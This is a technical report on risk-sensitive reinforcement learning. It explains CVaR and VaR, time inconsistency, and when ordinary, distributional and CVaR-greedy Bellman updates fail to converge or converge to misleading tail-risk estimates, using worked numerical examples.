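# When risk-sensitive value estimates fail to converge, and whether it matters for safety

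## Returns, risk measures and what convergence means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The usual aim is the highest average reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives rare bad outcomes more weight than an average does. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) give two cases where the average is misleading: a self-driving car that shortens its mean travel time by accepting a small chance of collision, and a treatment plan that improves expected outcomes but occasionally harms patients in a minority group.

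Many of these methods rely on a value estimate, a number for how well the agent can expect to do from a given situation. The program improves the estimate by repeating the same update many times. For average reward, a short proof shows that the estimate converges to the right value. When a risk measure replaces the average, the proof may no longer apply, and sometimes the estimate does not converge to the right value.

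### The decision process and its value updates

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy can also use anything that happened earlier in the run.

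The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Every step involves chance, so even a fixed policy produces different returns on different runs. The probabilities of those returns make up the policy's return distribution.

The ordinary value of a state is the average return from that state onward. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, and the Bellman operator turns this identity into an update. It takes any table V of estimates, one number per state, and computes a new table:

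(TV)(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

Here s′ ranges over the possible next states, and P(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. A second version searches for the best policy by computing the right-hand side for every action and keeping the largest result.

Both versions are contractions when the distance between two tables is measured by their largest disagreement in any state. Suppose that distance is d. The reward cancels because it is the same for both tables. Averaging over next states leaves a disagreement of at most d, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γd. Taking the maximum over actions preserves this bound, because if two lists differ by at most some amount entry by entry, so do their maxima. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* give this argument. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, from 1922, a contraction on a complete space, meaning one with no limit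 points missing, has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to it from any start.

A process with a single state illustrates the theorem. If every step gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the update is V ← 1 + 0.9V. Starting from 0, the first four estimates are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44, and the fiftieth is 9.95. Starting from 100, the first three are 91, 82.9 and 75.6. Both sequences converge to 10, the only solution of V = 1 + 0.9V, and each update removes a tenth of the remaining error. Jamieson derives the general bound in lecture slides for a University of Washington course. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the estimates start at zero, the error after k updates is at most γᵏ/(1 − γ).

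Small changes to the update break this. With γ = 1 the estimates run 1, 2, 3 and never stop, because V = 1 + V has no solution. The update V ← 1 − V does have a fixed point, 0.5, but from 0 it produces 1, 0, 1, 0 for ever. (Nobody trains an agent with that update. It is just the smallest example of a fixed point that repetition does not find.)

For average return, convergence has two further benefits. First, the agent can attain the fixed point of the maximising operator by picking the action with the best estimate in each state. This greedy policy needs no memory and does as well as any history-dependent policy. Second, small errors in the estimates do limited harm. Jamieson shows that if the estimates are within ε of the truth, the greedy policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε at γ = 0.9. The operators also matter to agents that learn from experience. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos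 (2017) point out in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that the operators describe the expected behaviour of popular learning algorithms such as Q-learning.

### VaR, CVaR and entropic risk

A risk measure turns a distribution of returns into one number. For example, suppose a lottery returns −100 with probability 0.02, 0 with probability 0.08, and 10 with probability 0.90. Its average return is 7, which looks better than a sure 5.

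The value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the return, which is the smallest number z such that the return is at most z with probability at least α. At α = 0.05 the lottery's VaR is 0, because the return is at most −100 with probability 0.02 and at most 0 with probability 0.10. VaR gives the point where the tail begins but doesn't measure how far the tail extends, so it would still be 0 if the −100 were −1,000,000.

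Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average of the worst α share of returns. At α = 0.05 that share consists of the 2 per cent of cases at −100 and another 3 per cent at 0, so

CVaR = (0.02 × (−100) + 0.03 × 0) / 0.05 = −40

The sure 5 is now clearly the better choice. At α = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return. A common shortcut is to define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the VaR. Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that this is correct for continuous distributions. But the lottery has a lump of probability at 0, and the shortcut averages over the worst 10 per cent and gives −20.

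There is a second way to compute the same quantity, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. For a return Z it reads

CVaR = max over s of { s − E[(s − Z)₊] / α }

where E is the average and (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The term E[(s − Z)₊] is the average shortfall below a threshold s. For the lottery at α = 0.05, s = −50 gives −70, s = 0 gives −40 and s = 10 gives −50. The best threshold is 0, which is the VaR, and the maximum is −40 as before. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, note that the α-quantile always attains the maximum. The formula looks like a detour, but it has a great advantage: once s is fixed, what remains inside is an ordinary average, and averages are what Bellman updates handle well.

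Another risk measure, entropic risk, is based on exponential utility. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnagaladda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) uses the form (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)] for the entropic value of a return Z, where a negative β is risk-averse and a positive β is risk-seeking. For β near zero, this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. The lottery has a variance of 241, so at β = −0.01 the approximation gives 5.8, and the exact value is 5.3. At β = −0.1 the approximation gives −5, but the exact value is −61, because the exponential puts enormous weight on the one terrible result and the variance captures little of that.

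Papers differ in their signs and levels, which often causes confusion. This report uses returns, so higher is better, the danger lies in the lower tail, and a smaller α means more caution. Work from finance often uses losses instead. Rockafellar and Uryasev consider the upper tail of the loss, minimise where the formula above maximises, and use levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, so their 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here. They also write β for the level and α for the threshold. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) writes β for the level too, but applies it to the lower tail of a reward. Since the same letter can refer to either tail, it is safer to check which end of the distribution a formula averages.

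### One measurement or many

There are two ways to apply CVaR to an agent that acts over many steps. Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the return of the whole run. It is the average return over the worst α share of runs, which is what most people mean by tail risk.

Nested CVaR, also called dynamic CVaR, applies CVaR at every step to the reward plus the value of the next state. Its update is a contraction, so it converges, but the limit need not describe the lower tail of the whole run's return.

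The static version tends to suit safety-critical applications better because, as Muni and colleagues point out, it directly measures the tail of the agent's total return. But it does not break down into steps. The Bellman operator depends on the overall average being a weighted average of the branch averages. CVaR lacks this property because the worst 5 per cent of all runs need not be the worst 5 per cent of each branch put together; they may all come from one unlucky branch.

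### Time inconsistency

An agent is time-consistent if it can rely on its later self to carry out its plan. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) treats time consistency as the most basic requirement for long-run planning. An agent that evaluates plans by static CVaR and recalculates it at each state can violate this requirement.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with α = 0.1. An agent in state A can make a move that ends the run with a return of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. At B it can take a sure 0, or a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Over whole runs from A, the worst tenth are the ones that reach B, whichever option the agent plans to take there. If it plans to take the sure 0, those runs all return 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it plans to gamble, they average 0.9 ×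 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, so it should plan to gamble. But if it reaches B and applies α = 0.1 again to what lies ahead, the gamble's CVaR is −2 and the sure option's is 0, so the agent drops its plan.

Neither calculation contains an error. Viewed from A, reaching B is already bad luck, and every outcome there falls in the worst tenth, so the agent should choose by the plain average. Viewed from B, the agent no longer counts the bad luck of getting there and assesses risk only over what can still happen.

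In that example, the fixed rule "gamble at B" would have been good enough, but often no fixed rule is, because the best action depends on the reward already collected. Suppose a run has two steps and no discounting. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 3 with equal chance, and either way the agent reaches state C. There it chooses between a sure 1 and a coin flip for 0 or 4. With α = 0.75, which is mildly cautious and keeps the arithmetic short, the four possible plans compare as follows.

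| Action at C after collecting 0 | Action at C after collecting 3 | Returns (probability) | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 1 | Sure 1 | 1 (0.50), 4 (0.50) | 2.00 |
| Sure 1 | Coin flip | 1 (0.50), 3 (0.25), 7 (0.25) | 1.67 |
| Coin flip | Coin flip | 0, 3, 4, 7 (0.25 each) | 2.33 |
| Coin flip | Sure 1 | 0 (0.25), 4 (0.75) | 2.67 |

The best plan flips the coin only if the first step paid nothing. This is because the threshold form of CVaR counts any return above a threshold as equal to the threshold, and the best threshold for this plan is 4. After collecting 0, flipping leads to a total of 0 or 4. Neither is above the threshold, so flipping is better because its average is higher. After collecting 3, flipping leads to a total of 3 or 7, but the 7 counts only as 4. Flipping is then worth 3.5, while not flipping gives a certain 4.

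Lim and Malik describe a different effect of the past. An agent that has already collected a large total can take riskier actions, presumably because even a poor result would keep that total out of the tail. In either case, a memoryless policy cannot distinguish the two arrivals at C. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) also links the inconsistency of static risk to optimal policies that are not memoryless. A value table with one entry for C cannot distinguish the two arrivals either, unless the program adds what the agent has collected to the state.

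### Three failures

With average return, one inequality guarantees that the estimate converges, that it converges to the right quantity, and that some policy attains that quantity. Each of these guarantees can fail on its own when a risk measure replaces average return.

The estimate may keep swinging between values, as it does under the update V ← 1 − V, or grow without limit. The trained policy then depends on when training stopped. This failure is at least visible, because the estimate keeps changing, but it is easy to confuse with slow convergence. At γ = 0.99, even a guaranteed contraction may need about 69 updates to halve its error.

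An estimate can also converge to the value of the wrong policy or the wrong objective. When Gagne and Dayan's agent applies α = 0.1 afresh at B, it takes the sure 0 and estimates a CVaR of 0. The estimate is accurate, since the worst tenth of its runs average 0, but a policy with a value of 0.7 was available. Lim and Malik prove that the CVaR-greedy update, which picks each next action by the CVaR of future return, can likewise miss the best policy for both static and nested CVaR. Training curves don't reveal this fault, and testing the policy may only confirm the estimated value. An engineer needs a better policy for comparison, or a proof about the update, to detect it.

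Finally, the estimate may settle on a number that no policy attains. Muni and colleagues examine a classical operator whose values represent the negative of the expected shortfall below a target. Its only bounded fixed point is zero everywhere, which would mean that the agent never falls short of any target, however high. Godbout and Durand study a subtler case, in a family of methods that track a changing risk level. They define the evaluation gap as the value an algorithm reports for its policy minus the policy's true static CVaR. They prove that this gap is never negative for these methods, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

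The type of failure matters when someone uses the estimate to decide whether a system is safe enough. Suppose a hospital will deploy a treatment planner only if its static CVaR at α = 0.01 is above −10. If the estimate never settles, the hospital has no stable figure to compare with that threshold. If the algorithm finds the best policy for the wrong objective, that policy may still meet the threshold when its static CVaR is computed correctly, but patients miss out on a better one. If the algorithm outputs −8 for a policy whose true static CVaR is −30, the hospital approves a system that it should have rejected under its own rule.

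Independent test runs can expose such a gap only if they include outcomes from the tail. Of a thousand runs, ten fall in the worst 1 per cent. But a catastrophe with a one in ten thousand chance per run has about a 90 per cent chance of not occurring in any of them, so a test of this size would usually miss the event that makes the reported value wrong.

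## Learning the distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns for each state and action, and a program can compute CVaR or any other risk measure from that estimate. The program learns the distributions by repeated updates, much as it learns ordinary values. The updates converge to the true distributions when the policy is fixed. If the program improves the policy during the updates, their means still converge, but the distributions may not.

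### The update for a fixed policy

Let Z(s,a) be the random return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It satisfies

Z(s,a) = R + γ Z(s′,a′)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ the next state and a′ the action that the policy picks there. All three are random, and the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. The distributional Bellman operator turns this identity into an update. It takes the current estimates of the distributions at the next states, mixes them according to how likely each next state and action is, shrinks the mixture towards zero by the factor γ, and shifts it by the reward.

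The lecture slides *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, by Munos, Bellemare and colleagues, contain an example with one state, where each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and γ = ½. The average return is 1. Suppose the first estimate is that the return is always 0. After one update, the estimate is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After two, it is 0, ½, 1 or 1½, each with probability ¼, and after three, it is eight equally likely values from 0 to 1¾. The estimates approach the uniform distribution between 0 and 2, which is the true distribution of the return because the rewards are its binary digits.

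To prove that this always works, we need a distance between distributions. The 1-Wasserstein distance lines up two distributions from worst outcome to best, pairs outcomes of equal rank, and averages the gaps:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |q₁(u) − q₂(u)| du

Here q₁(u) and q₂(u) are the u-quantiles of the two distributions. More generally, Wₚ averages the p-th powers of the gaps and takes the p-th root, and W∞ is the largest gap. No other way of matching the outcomes gives a smaller distance than pairing them by rank. In the binary example, the W₁ distance to the true distribution is 1 at the start, then ½, then ¼.

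That halving is an instance of a general result that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos prove in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the distance between two complete sets of estimates by the largest Wasserstein distance between them at any state and action, the "maximal form" of the metric. The update is a contraction in this distance, with factor γ.

To prove this, suppose two sets of estimates are a distance d apart in the maximal form of W₁. We update both using the same reward r and the same next pair (s′,a′). We then draw one number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and take the u-quantile of each estimate at (s′,a′), written q₁(u) and q₂(u). The updated returns are r + γq₁(u) and r + γq₂(u). The reward cancels, which leaves a gap of γ|q₁(u) − q₂(u)|. Averaged over u, this gap is at most γd for every next pair, so it is at most γd overall. This pairing has an average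 gap of at most γd, so the Wasserstein distance cannot be larger. The same argument works for every p, with p-th powers of the gaps in place of the gaps themselves.

Banach's theorem then gives a single fixed point, which must be the true return distribution because that distribution satisfies the equation. The averages, variances and higher moments all converge. If the averages are already correct and the reward is independent of what follows, each update multiplies the largest error in the variance by at most γ². While the averages are still wrong, the error in the variance can grow for a time.

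Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *A Spectral Revisit of the Distributional Bellman Operator under the Cramér Metric* that contraction in Wasserstein distances generally needs restrictive assumptions. This seems too pessimistic for a fixed policy. The proof above needs the returns to have finite moments, which bounded rewards guarantee, and Wang and colleagues assume bounded rewards for their own theorem.

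### Distances in which the update does not contract

Whether the update is a contraction depends on the choice of distance. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* lists three other common measures in which it is not. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest such difference over events of the form "the return is at most z". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

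In a process with one state, zero reward and γ = 0.9, the estimated return distribution can converge under one measure of distance but not under others. The true return is 0. If the first estimate is a certain return of 1, then after k updates it is a certain return of 0.9ᵏ. The Wasserstein distance to the true distribution is also 0.9ᵏ, which goes to zero. But the two distributions always put all their probability on different values, so the total variation and Kolmogorov distances stay at 1 and the KL divergence stays infinite.

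After fifty updates the estimate is off by only 0.005, but it puts the probability that the return is 0 or less at zero, when the correct probability is one. Convergence in Wasserstein distance therefore does not guarantee good estimates of the chance of crossing an exact threshold.

### Storing a distribution with finitely many numbers

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so programs use one of two approximations. The categorical method fixes a list of possible returns, called atoms, and learns their probabilities. The quantile method fixes equal probabilities and learns the returns. After each update, both methods need a step called projection, which fits the new distribution back into the chosen form.

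With fixed atoms, the projection splits each return's probability between the two neighbouring atoms in proportion to how close they are. If there are atoms at 1 and 2, a return of 1.4 puts 60 per cent of its probability on 1 and 40 per cent on 2, which preserves the average. Returns outside the range go to the nearest end atom. The agent C51, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos trained on Atari video games, has 51 atoms between −10 and 10. That range suited the games, but it would distort the lottery from the previous section, which returns −100 with probability 0.02. C51 would record the −100 as −10, and the CVaR at α = 0.05 would come out as −4 instead of −40.

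The natural distance for this method is the Cramér distance. It uses the cumulative distribution function F(z), the probability that the return is at most z:

ℓ₂ = ( ∫ (F₁(z) − F₂(z))² dz )^½

Wang and colleagues prove contraction in this distance by checking each operation in the update separately. Shifting both distributions by the same reward doesn't change the integral, and averaging over random rewards or next states cannot increase the distance. Multiplying returns by γ compresses the horizontal axis, which multiplies the integral by γ and the distance, which is its square root, by √γ. The whole update therefore contracts with factor √γ. They also rewrite the update in terms of frequencies so that mathematicians can study it with the tools of linear operators, without changing the update or its limit. Their analysis covers only fixed policies.

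The contraction factor is √γ rather than γ mostly because of the units, not because convergence is slower. Two deterministic returns that differ by D have a Cramér distance of √D, so multiplying their difference by γ multiplies the Cramér distance by √γ.

*An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) shows that projection does not undo this progress. The splitting rule, which began as a heuristic, finds the distribution on the atoms that is closest in Cramér distance to the unprojected one. Like dropping a perpendicular onto a plane, this never moves two distributions further apart, so the projected update still contracts with factor √γ.

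The same paper shows that the projected update is not generally a contraction in Wₚ for p above 1. Suppose the only atoms are 0 and 1, the reward is 0 and γ = 0.9. Two certain returns of 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.1 apart. The update moves them to 0.45 and 0.54, and the projection turns them into random returns that equal 1 with probability 0.45 and 0.54, and 0 otherwise. Their W₂ distance is now √0.09 = 0.3, three times the original distance. In W₁, the projected update does contract, with factor γ, because projecting two certain returns preserves their averages and keeps the higher return's projection at least as high at every rank, which leaves the W₁ distance between them unchanged.

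The fixed point of a projected update only approximates the true distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1 and m evenly spaced atoms, *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) gives a bound of 1/((1−γ)√(m−1)) on the Cramér distance between them. With 51 atoms and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 1.4, and halving it takes roughly four times as many atoms.

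The quantile method instead cuts the distribution into N slices of equal probability and stores the median of each. With N = 10, it keeps the quantiles at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Storing the medians minimises the W₁ distance to the original distribution. Munos and colleagues report that the projected update is a contraction in a Wasserstein distance. In the case of W∞, which is the largest gap between two quantile curves, the update multiplies that gap by at most γ. The projection then reads both curves at the same few levels, which cannot widen the gap, so the projected update is a contraction with factor γ.

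Contraction does not guarantee that the stored distribution is accurate. For the lottery, ten quantiles give one value of 0 and nine values of 10. The −100 is missing because its probability of 0.02 is below the lowest stored level. As a result, the average is 9 instead of 7, and the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0 instead of −40.

Learning from experience adds another obstacle, because the agent sees only one sampled outcome at a time. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* shows that adjusting the estimate to reduce its Wasserstein distance to each sample can fail. Suppose the true outcome is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, and the estimate puts probability p on 0. Its W₁ distance from the true distribution is |p − ½|, so p = ½ is best. But each sample is either 0 or 1, and the average distance to the samples is ½ for every p, so minimizing that average doesn't favor p = ½ over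 any other value.

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos also tested this in a small grid world with a cliff, where the policy followed a safe path except for random moves 10 per cent of the time. They ran 10,000 simulations from each state to find the true distributions. Training on the sampled Wasserstein distance converged to distributions that did not match the true ones very well, while the categorical method captured the variance much more accurately. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that C51 has the Cramér projection built in, although its training loss is a different measure, cross-entropy.

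### How distribution error becomes risk error

Suppose an estimate is close to the true distribution in W₁. Its CVaR may still be far off, because CVaR puts all its weight on a small part of the distribution. In terms of quantiles,

CVaR = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

The difference between two CVaRs is therefore at most (1/α) ∫₀^α |q₁(u) − q₂(u)| du. That integral covers only part of the range in the definition of W₁, so it cannot exceed W₁. This gives

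|CVaR₁ − CVaR₂| ≤ W₁ / α

If the W₁ error is 0.5, the CVaR can be wrong by up to 10 at α = 0.05 and by up to 50 at α = 0.01.

The bound is attained when all the error is in the tail. Suppose the true return is −10 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, and the estimated return is always 0. The W₁ distance is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The estimated mean is off by 0.5, but the estimated CVaR at α = 0.05 is off by 10.

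Other Wasserstein distances magnify the error less. By the same reasoning, an error measured in Wₚ is divided by α^(1/p), so a W₂ error of 0.5 allows a CVaR error of up to about 2.2 at α = 0.05. A W∞ error is not magnified, but a small W∞ error is much harder to achieve because every quantile must be accurate.

VaR has no such bound. For example, suppose one return is −100 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, and another is −100 with probability 0.0499 and 0 otherwise. The W₁ distance between them is 0.01, and their CVaRs at α = 0.05 differ by 0.2, but their VaRs at the same level are −100 and 0. This is a good reason to prefer CVaR when the distribution is only an estimate.

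How much the factor 1/α matters depends on where the error comes from. If the program has not run for long enough, relatively few more updates will reduce the error enough. Reducing it by a factor of 20 takes 29 more updates at γ = 0.9 and about 300 more at γ = 0.99.

Error from the atoms is harder to reduce. Splitting a return between two neighbouring atoms moves the distribution by at most half the spacing in W₁, and over repeated updates these errors add up to at most half the spacing divided by 1 − γ. With 51 atoms between 0 and 10, the spacing is 0.2, so at γ = 0.9 the W₁ error is at most 1. The bound on the CVaR error at α = 0.05 is then 20, which is useless because all returns lie between 0 and 10. Using this bound to guarantee a CVaR error of at most 1 takes 1,001 atoms. The true error is often much smaller, but the engineer cannot rely on that.

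If the fixed atoms cover every possible return, the CVaR at the fixed point never makes a fixed policy look safer than it is. Splitting a return between two neighbouring atoms keeps its average but spreads it out. For any threshold, this can raise the average shortfall but never lower it, so by the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula the CVaR can fall but never rise. Later updates preserve this ordering. The guarantee fails if some returns lie below the lowest atom, as with the lottery and C51's range. The quantile method has no such guarantee, even when its values can be anything, because it may drop a rare catastrophe altogether.

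### When the policy changes with the estimate

So far the policy has been fixed. To find a good policy, a program can use a greedy version of the update. At each next state, it compares actions only by their estimated average return, picks the highest, and copies that action's distribution.

The average of the updated distribution is the ordinary Bellman update of the averages, so the averages contract with factor γ and converge to the best achievable values, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The distributions are not guaranteed to do the same, because a tiny change in the averages of two actions can switch which one is chosen, and the two actions may carry completely different risks.

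Bellemare, Dabney and Munos give an example with two states and no discounting. The first state always leads to the second without reward. In the second state, the agent chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a gamble, which gives ε + 1 or ε − 1 with equal chance. Either choice ends the run. ε is small and positive, so the gamble has the higher average and is the only optimal action. Suppose the estimates are right everywhere except that the gamble's estimated average is −ε instead of ε. With ε = 0.01, one greedy update has the following effect.

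| | True return | Estimate | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 0.01 ± 1 | 0.01 ± 1 | 0 |
| Second state, safe action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second state, gamble | 0.01 ± 1 | −0.01 ± 1 | 0.01 ± 1 |
| Largest W₁ error | – | 0.02 | 1 |

The gamble appears slightly worse than the safe action, so the update copies the safe action's certain return of 0 to the first state. The largest error grows from 0.02 to 1, which a contraction would not allow. The ratio of the new error to the old grows without limit as ε shrinks, even with a discount factor below 1. A more technical argument extends the result to any distance that distinguishes the estimates before the update from those after it. Munos and colleagues point out that the greedy update is not even continuous. The copied distribution jumps from a coin flip to a certain 0 when the gamble's average falls below zero.

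One update moves the first state's CVaR at α = 0.05 from the correct −0.99 to 0, which hides the entire risk, but it changes the estimated average by only 0.01.

In this case the error is temporary. The same update corrects the estimate for the gamble, and the next update restores the estimate for the first state. Estimates may still converge when the operator is not a contraction, but the usual guarantee does not apply.

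### Ties that never settle

If ε is exactly 0, both actions have an average of 0, so both are optimal and the update needs a rule for breaking the tie. The paper's second negative result uses a deliberately awkward rule, which picks the gamble if the estimate for the first state is a certain 0 and the safe action otherwise. Starting from 0, the update copies the gamble and the estimate becomes ±1. The next update copies the safe action and returns it to 0. The distribution alternates forever, and no fixed point exists. The average stays at 0, while the CVaR at α = 0.05 alternates between 0 and −1.

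Even if a fixed point exists, the updates need not reach it. The third result has one state, γ = ½ and two actions. One pays ½ for certain and the other pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, so every policy has an average return of 1. Their distributions are quite different:

| Policy | Return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the certain ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Always gamble | Uniform from 0 to 2 | 0.05 |
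| Take ½ once, then always gamble | Uniform from ½ to 1½ | 0.525 |

The last policy is non-stationary, meaning its rule for choosing actions changes over time. No stationary policy produces the same distribution, because one that gambles with any fixed probability above zero can return anything from 0 to 2. An update that switches between the actions can end up at the distribution of a non-stationary policy like this one, even though the update has a fixed point elsewhere.

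The paper's Theorem 1 still holds. If there are finitely many actions, the estimates get ever closer to the set of return distributions that come from sequences of optimal policies, but they may keep changing within that set forever. The theorem also shows that if the update always breaks ties between optimal policies in a fixed order, it has a unique fixed point, the return distribution of an optimal policy.

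If there is only one optimal policy, the set has a single member and the distributions converge. The proof has two stages. At first, the estimated averages may favour the wrong actions, and the distributions may not approach their limit. But the averages keep improving, and once their error is less than half the gap between the best and second-best actions, the greedy choice is always correct. From then on, the update is the fixed-policy update, which contracts. The first stage can be long if the two actions have nearly equal averages. At γ = 0.9, with an initial error of at most 20, a gap of 0.1 needs up to 57 updates and a gap of 0.001 needs up to 101.

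Later convergence proofs rely on the same assumption, that the optimal policy is unique. Munos and colleagues make it in their slides when they extend the result to the categorical method and to learning from samples. *ADDQ* (2025) makes it in its proof for a version of Q-learning that maintains two sets of estimates. The assumption is strong because decision processes generally have many optimal policies, as Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

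A fixed order for breaking ties does not guarantee convergence, because it applies only when two estimated averages are exactly equal, and before the limit they may never be. Suppose two states, C and D, give no reward and lead to each other, so that both have a true value of 0. Start with estimates of 1 for C and −1 for D. At γ = 0.9 the next estimates are −0.9 and 0.9, then 0.81 and −0.81, and so on. Now add a state where the agent chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to C, and a gamble, which gives 1 or −1 with equal probability and leads to D. The two actions have the same true average, but the safe action has the higher estimated average after one update and the gamble after the next. This alternation continues forever, so the tie-breaking rule never applies.

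A state that leads to this choice has the same problem. Its estimated distribution alternates between roughly 0 and ±0.9, and its CVaR at α = 0.05 alternates between roughly 0 and −0.9. After fifty updates the averages are correct to within 0.01, so training would look finished on a plot of the average value. An agent that learns from samples can also have this problem, because noise determines which of two tied actions looks better at any moment.

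None of this harms an agent that only wants the highest average return, because the tied actions have the same average. It matters when someone uses the learned distribution to estimate CVaR or the probability of a disaster, because the estimate may describe the safe action while the deployed agent takes the gamble. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, find a similar problem for objectives other than the average. For a broad class of objectives, the value of the objective converges, but the distributions may not, depending on how the program breaks ties.

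### Making the distributions converge

One way to remove the jumps is to stop choosing a single best action. Jhaveri and colleagues study an update that gives every action some probability, with better actions more likely. The temperature τ controls how strongly the policy favours the best actions. The agent is also penalised, in proportion to τ, for departing from a reference policy, such as picking actions at random. For each τ above zero, there is exactly one optimal policy, and it changes smoothly with the estimated averages.

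They prove that the distributions then converge. After n updates, the error in W₁ is at most a constant times nγⁿ / ((1−γ)√τ), multiplied by the initial error. However, the limit includes the penalties, so it is not quite the distribution of ordinary returns. Lowering τ reduces that distortion but weakens the bound, which is a hundred times larger at τ = 0.0001 than at τ = 1.

Simply letting τ go to zero brings back some of the ambiguity, because in general the policies may not converge. Jhaveri and colleagues avoid this by choosing actions at temperature τ and estimating the averages at a much lower temperature σ, for example σ = τ². As both go to zero, the policy converges to one that follows the reference policy but leaves out every suboptimal action. If the reference policy is uniformly random, this limiting policy chooses among all optimal actions with equal probability. When there are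 finitely many actions, and under a mild condition on the reference policy, the policy's return distribution also converges. The proof does not establish how low the temperature must be for a given accuracy.

The method gives the CVaR a definite limit, but it does not search for the policy with the best CVaR among those with the same average return. In one of their examples (with γ = ½), the agent chooses between a certain return of 2 and a gamble that returns 0 or 4 with equal chance, so both options average 2. Picking equally between them returns 0 a quarter of the time, so the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0. Always taking the certain return has the same average but a CVaR of 2.

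A simpler remedy is to stop changing the policy once the averages have settled, fix how it breaks ties, and then run the fixed-policy update. That update is a contraction, so the distributions converge to those of the deployed policy's returns, apart from the error due to atoms or quantiles. Jhaveri and colleagues' algorithm also finds a policy first and then evaluates it. The separation works because the tail estimates play no part in choosing actions, whereas an agent that picks actions by their CVaR relies on those estimates while they are still changing.

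## Choosing actions by the CVaR of future reward

Once a program has learned a return distribution for every action, it can act cautiously by picking the action whose distribution has the highest CVaR. This is the most common method in deep risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, and programs that use it usually apply the same rule inside the update that learns the distributions. The policy and the tail estimates then depend on each other. In some problems this process never converges, and in others it converges quickly to a policy whose CVaR is far below the best available.

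### The CVaR-greedy update

The greedy update in the previous section compared the actions in the next state by their average return and copied the distribution of the best one. The CVaR-greedy update changes only the comparison:

Z(s,a) ← R + γ Z(s′,a*), where a* is the action a′ with the highest CVaR of Z(s′,a′)

Suppose that in the next state the agent can choose between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a coin flip that gives 0 or 4. An update that compares averages chooses the coin flip, which averages 2. At α = 0.05, the CVaR-greedy update chooses the guaranteed 1, because the coin flip's CVaR is 0. Both updates then copy the chosen action's whole reward distribution, not just its lower tail.

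*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method. Its neural network takes a state and a level u between 0 and 1, and outputs the u-quantile of the return for each action. The training loss penalises errors unequally. At u = 0.05, it gives a sampled return below the estimate 19 times the weight of one above it, so the estimate settles where 5 per cent of returns lie below it.

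To estimate an average return, the program draws many quantile levels between 0 and 1 and averages the network's outputs. To estimate CVaR at α = 0.05, it draws the levels between 0 and 0.05 instead, so an engineer can make a risk-neutral agent cautious by changing the sampling range. During training, the program chooses actions by this CVaR estimate but learns from quantiles at all levels between 0 and 1, so the network still represents the full distribution.

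Dabney and colleagues tested such agents on Atari games but did not prove that the risk-sensitive version converges. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, came closer to a theory. To help an agent find a policy with a good CVaR from little experience, they made rarely tried actions look attractive. Their method lowers the estimated cumulative distribution function of an action's return by c/√n and replaces negative values with zero. Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and c is a constant. This moves the worst outcomes to the top of the range. With c = 1 and 100 tries, the worst 10 per cent of outcomes become the best possible return, and the CVaR at α = 0.05 is the average of what used to lie between the 10th and 15th percentiles.

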